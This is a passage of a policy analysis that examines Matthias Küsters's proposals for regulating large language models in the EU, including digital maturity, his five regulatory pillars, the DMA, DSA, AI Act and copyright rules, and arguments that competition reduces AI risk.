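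Küsters also worried about where large language models came from. The KI Bundesverband, a German association of AI companies, estimated that 73% came from the United States and 15% from China, leaving 12% for the rest of the world, including Europe. Of the 14 models in Küsters's own table, 12 came from American-owned companies or China's Baidu. The other two were versions of BLOOM, an open model built by a large group of researchers.

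Küsters argued that Europeans could not look inside most of these language models, so they could neither trace the value judgements in them nor easily adapt them to European needs. Geopolitical rivalry made relying on them riskier. These concerns were part of his case for a publicly funded European model. He acknowledged that the case assumed language models would prove as revolutionary as researchers and consultants predicted.

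By April 2024 his priorities had changed. In the cep paper *Sprachtechnologie als Wettbewerbsvorteil der EU*, he complained that Europe concentrated on flagship projects and did too little to get language models into ordinary businesses. He thought building European models still made sense in the long run, but small and medium-sized firms could not wait for them. These firms should adapt existing models, including American ones, with their own data. Starting early, he said, would give them more time to experiment.

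Küsters suggested thinking of generative AI as millions of interns who are imaginative and cheap, but imprecise and somewhat unpredictable. Since no method could rule out false answers completely, he thought a firm should decide what error rate it can tolerate for each use by asking beforehand whether a false answer would do serious damage or be easy to correct. Air Canada had to pay damages after its customer-service chatbot misled a passenger about fares. Letting a model look up documents before it answers reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In one medical evaluation he cites, up to 30% of the statements made by the best such system were not supported by sources.

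Küsters was now less worried about firms becoming dependent on one supplier. He argued that because people control language models in ordinary language, a firm can replace one model with another without much specialised code, so a supplier who raises prices will lose customers. This is plausible for a firm that only types questions into a chatbot, but less so for one that follows the rest of his advice, trains a model further on its own documents and connects it to its purchasing system. That firm would have to repeat much of the work when it switched.

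Easy switching also protects a firm from dependence on a single supplier, but it does little for Europe while the alternatives still come from the United States and China. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Küsters had recommended open models to small firms partly to limit dependence. A firm can run such a model on its own servers, where no supplier can switch it off, but if it wants the best open model, it now relies on Chinese developers for the next version.

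## Digital maturity and the five-pillar proposal

To address the harms he expected, Küsters first proposed educating the people who use language models. He opposed a ban, as well as detailed rules that might slow innovation in a fast-changing field. He argued that Europe first needed digital maturity, meaning informed use of the models across society, and called this the decisive condition for safe and productive development. He suggested public information campaigns and lessons for pupils and students.

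His main reason for this order was uncertainty. Research on large language models was young, and outsiders could hardly examine OpenAI's model. Lawmakers also faced two quite different problems. Chatbots can produce harmful text such as hate speech, which calls for moderation. They can also discriminate without anyone intending it, for instance when a firm uses a model in hiring without checking the training data. Anyone writing detailed rules in January 2023 would have had to guess how both problems would develop.

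Besides skill, the German word *Mündigkeit* covers being legally old enough to make one's own decisions. In 1784 Immanuel Kant defined the Enlightenment as people's escape from an immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*) that was their own fault. Küsters and cep's director Henning Vöpel took up this tradition in a March 2023 article for Tagesspiegel Background, "Fürchtet euch nicht!" ("Be not afraid!"), whose subtitle says that AI does not mean the end of the Enlightenment. Küsters and Vöpel (2024), in *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("Fewer AI risks through more competition"), cite the article for the idea that generative AI makes people's ability to tell right from wrong more important. They also asked politicians and journalists to stop describing AI systems with loaded words such as "knowledge". Someone who understands that a chatbot continues text is more likely to look up a legal case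 it cites than someone who thinks it knows the law.

### Errors that users cannot see

Informed users can correct only the errors they notice, and Küsters himself wrote that a model's summaries may contain mistakes or hide uncertainty without users realising. Trained reviewers of scientific abstracts missed about a third of the generated text, and a public information campaign is unlikely to make ordinary readers better at spotting it than those reviewers.

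Bias is even harder to see. If a model rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's, each rating can look reasonable, and someone would have to compare hundreds of them to see the pattern. The applicant does not use the tool, so her digital maturity cannot protect her.

Digital maturity helps people decide when to check an answer, but it does little about faults in the training data. Fixing those requires someone with access to the model and the power to demand changes. Küsters partly accepted this, since he wanted legal and economic rules alongside education. That makes digital maturity one useful measure among several, so "decisive" is too strong a word for it.

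The AI Act includes a modest version of the idea. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, requires providers and deployers to make sure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". This helps a recruiter who uses a CV tool, but not the general public. In November 2025 the Commission proposed softening this duty, so that the Commission and the member states would only encourage firms to train their staff. Küsters put teaching the public first, but EU lawmakers could do less about it than about his other measures, because it is mostly a matter for the member states and the EU has little power over what schools teach.

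### The gap in platform law

Küsters looked at two other new EU laws before turning to the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act places special duties on gatekeepers, which are very large platform companies that other businesses need to reach their customers. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other risks in online services, and is strictest for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. He thought neither law would cover OpenAI soon.

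Küsters gave the gatekeeper thresholds as €6.5 billion in annual turnover and 45 million monthly users, and expected OpenAI to stay below them for a long time unless a big technology company bought it. The turnover figure comes from the Commission's 2020 proposal. The adopted law, which had been in force for almost three months when he published, sets the threshold at €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU.

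The higher figure supports his conclusion, but he left out an alternative criterion that weakens it. A company can also qualify with a market value of €75 billion. He reports that investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in January 2023. In October 2024, they valued it at $157 billion.

OpenAI is still not a gatekeeper, mainly because the law covers only listed types of service, such as search engines, browsers and virtual assistants, a limit Küsters did not mention. The ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, points out that a company's AI services alone cannot make it a gatekeeper unless they fit one of these types. The law defines a virtual assistant as a service that answers requests and on that basis "provides access to other services" or controls devices. The law firm Hausfeld explains in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that lawmakers had Alexa and Siri in mind,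 so it is unclear whether a chatbot that mainly answers questions qualifies.

The European Commission has left the Digital Markets Act (DMA) unchanged. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In the accompanying questions and answers, *DMA Review*, the Commission says it will assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

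Küsters thought the Digital Services Act would become relevant if Microsoft built ChatGPT into its search engine Bing. OpenAI later built web search into ChatGPT itself, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things.

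Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function's 159.1 million users. Commentators disagree about how far it covers ordinary conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If a voter asks ChatGPT about a candidate and it answers without searching the web, the answer could mislead as badly as one based on a search, but might fall outside the assessment.

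Vermeulen and Lemoine add that gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", because the Digital Markets Act also covers search engines. OpenAI could still contest it. Microsoft persuaded the European Commission that Bing did not have a gatekeeper's position, even though Microsoft is a gatekeeper for other services.

### Transparency of models

Küsters asked lawmakers to confine themselves to five "pillars". He took some of them from a discussion about ChatGPT in university teaching, particularly from Thorsten Hiltmann, a professor at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. The university held the discussion ten days before Küsters published.

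Under the transparency pillar, developers should disclose which texts they trained a model on and what logic its algorithms follow. Küsters hoped that researchers could then compare models more thoroughly, and pointed to Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a Stanford project that proposed a common method. Researchers can run most such comparisons on a closed model by sending it questions. But they need the training data to check whether it included the test questions, in which case a high score may only reflect memorization.

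The AI Act meets about half of this demand. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, following a template from the Commission. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The summary describes the main sources without listing every work, so an author may learn that a developer used a certain website but not whether it used a particular article. The authorities can request technical documentation, and firms that build on the model receive a smaller set of information, but the public gets neither.

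### Competition among providers

The second pillar is a task for competition authorities and lawmakers. Küsters feared that many industries would come to depend on OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other firms' software use its models. OpenAI could then raise prices or favour its own products, much as the large platforms had done. He thought Anthropic's Claude was the only real competitor at the time, and that many other well-known models came from companies that already dominated digital markets. He suggested treating the owners of such models as gatekeepers if the models became an important input for other businesses.

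Yet Küsters did not expect a "winner-take-all" market in the very long run, because developers train similar models on similar data and cloud companies use the same chips. The two positions are compatible, since a temporary monopoly can do a lot of damage and the EU had taken many years to act against the existing platforms. The forecast warrants caution because he took it from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Similar technology also does not guarantee many suppliers when each must spend enormous sums on training. A small number of strong suppliers have since emerged.

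EU competition policy has so far concentrated on the older companies that control what AI developers need. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Alphabet must share search data and let other companies' AI services work with its products. These measures could help OpenAI as much as its smaller rivals. That would be consistent with another hope in Küsters's paper, that language models might break existing platforms' market power, but it would not stop OpenAI from becoming a bottleneck itself.

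### Fair access and a European model

Küsters worried that people and countries with less money would get a worse service. He cited a leaked price of $42 a month for a better version of ChatGPT, though OpenAI announced one for $20 within a week of his paper. His main proposal was that governments help pay for a large European model whose training data would reflect values such as fairness and accountability.

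To achieve this, he suggested training the model on publicly available scientific articles from many fields. Yet in the same paper he reports that Meta soon withdrew public access to Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific texts, because it misrepresented research and even produced antisemitic statements. Good sources do not ensure good answers, and a physics article contains little about fairness. Küsters also mentioned building on the open model BLOOM, which would have been cheaper than training from scratch but would not have settled the question of values.

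The EU has put more effort into computing than into a single public model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers, among the measures that accompany the law. OpenEuroLLM, a publicly supported European model project, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. Küsters and Vöpel put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI since 2019 at more than $13 billion, over 300 times as much. OpenEuroLLM's budget is enough to produce open models for Europe's smaller languages, but hardly enough to produce an alternative to the best American ones.

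### Standards for developers and users

The fourth and most demanding pillar would require developers to build in limits against hate speech, monitor their models' output to counter disinformation, and block abusive users. Küsters also considered European standards for training, with strict requirements on data protection, transparent algorithms and carbon neutrality. Users who publish a chatbot's text, for instance in a scientific article, would have to document that they used it and which prompts they entered.

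He called this pillar a guarantee of users' sovereignty, although most of its duties would give developers more control over users. It also goes further than the limited framework he had asked for. A duty to prevent hate speech can fit such a framework if the law sets the aim and leaves the method to the developer. A duty to monitor output is more intrusive because the developer would have to examine private conversations, including those his fifth pillar is meant to protect.

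Monitoring would not reliably find disinformation either. A false news report may be propaganda or material for a school lesson on propaganda, and the text can be identical in both cases. The harm depends on how the text is used, which the developer usually cannot see. A law aimed at the model therefore faces the same problem that the use-based risk approach was meant to solve.

Documenting prompts is feasible for a student who asks three questions, but much harder for an author who works with a chatbot over several weeks. No one could reproduce the text from the record, since the same prompt can produce different answers and developers keep changing their models. The record could still show an editor how much of the work was the author's own.

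The adopted Act relies on labelling instead and does not require anyone to publish prompts. Article 50 requires providers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Küsters had reported a very similar exception in a draft parliamentary amendment. Article 50 was due to apply from August 2026, although the Commission had proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

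Lawmakers have since moved a little closer to the limits on output he proposed. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026 according to the European Commission. Because the ban is narrow and the material clearly defined, it fits the idea of a framework better than his proposal to monitor disinformation.

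### Intellectual property and personal data

The fifth pillar consists mostly of questions. Developers usually collect training data from the internet without asking the people who wrote or drew it, and a model can then imitate a living artist. Küsters asked whether developers should have to get consent from all these people or pay them, but did not answer. He also raised confidentiality, noting that Amazon had warned its employees against sharing company secrets with ChatGPT.

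EU law already partly addressed consent. The 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. Developers therefore don't need to ask permission unless the author has objected. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such objections. It does not require them to pay authors, and an objection comes too late for a model already trained on the work.

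The scope of the 2019 rule is also disputed. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. If higher courts agree, developers may have to pay for licences even where the owner never objected.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, proved more useful for protecting personal data than the paper suggested. Italy's data protection authority used it to stop ChatGPT from operating there at the end of March 2023, two months after Küsters published and while the AI Act was still being negotiated. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

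### Competition as protection against risk

A year after the five-pillar proposal, Küsters and Vöpel centred their approach on competition, arguing that the AI sector tended towards concentration and winner-takes-all markets. Training a model costs a great deal and each additional use costs little, so the largest suppliers have the lowest cost per use. Partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI reinforced this advantage.

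They called regulation alone a "second-best" solution, an economists' term for the best result available when the ideal is out of reach. Rules for AI are expensive to enforce and may soon be out of date. They argued that more competition and clearer liability would balance risks and benefits better, because users could choose the balance they preferred. They still wanted the EU to implement the AI Act as quickly as possible.

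The argument uses what economists call a signalling game. Suppose one company tests its chatbot carefully and another does not. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company earns nothing extra from testing and may stop. If it can prove that it tests carefully, and the other company cannot cheaply imitate that proof, informed customers will choose it. For this to work, customers need real alternatives and enough digital maturity to understand the proof.

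This is a better case for digital maturity than the one in the 2023 paper, because customers only have to understand a trustworthy test result instead of finding the errors themselves. But somebody has to carry out the test and punish companies that lie about it. That usually takes regulation, so competition depends on the rules it was supposed to improve on. Küsters and Vöpel themselves recommend outside audits.

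Customers also care mainly about risks to themselves. One danger Küsters and Vöpel mention is that AI could spread information about making biological weapons. Someone who wants this information will choose the least careful supplier, and more competition gives them more suppliers to choose from. Liability could make carelessness expensive, but the EU has made uneven progress on it. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a planned AI liability directive. A revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies from 9 December 2026.

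Competition can also lead companies to take less care. Küsters and Vöpel write that pressure from investors probably pushed Microsoft to put ChatGPT's technology into Bing early, after which the search engine produced errors and bizarre answers. Google hurried out its chatbot Bard, which made a factual mistake in its first public demonstration, and its parent company Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Küsters and Vöpel blame the race to dominate the market, which they regard as typical of competition among a few large companies. They think the existential risk from AI would be lower with either a monopolist or many small competitors.

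They have little evidence for this last claim, which they base on an analogy with research showing that innovation peaks at a medium level of competition. Their example of successful competition policy, a 1956 antitrust case that forced the American telephone company Bell to license its patents for free, also concerns innovation rather than safety. They weaken the claim further by arguing that firms without competitors become sluggish and may therefore cause accidents, which would make a monopoly more dangerous. Even if the claim is right, it is of little practical use, because high training costs make a market of many small developers of leading models unlikely, and one more large rival could intensify the race.

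Governments face a similar temptation, because a country with its own leading AI companies gains from light rules, while one without them has less to lose by being strict with foreign suppliers. Küsters and Vöpel argue that if other countries do not regulate, a government's best response is not to regulate either, although all would be better off with common rules. They saw signs of this in the AI Act negotiations, when France and Germany did not want to burden their own companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Their solution was international agreement, and they hoped the size of the EU's market would lead other countries to adopt rules similar to the AI Act. But their proposal to build up European AI companies works against common rules, because European governments gain more from weaker rules as those companies become more successful.
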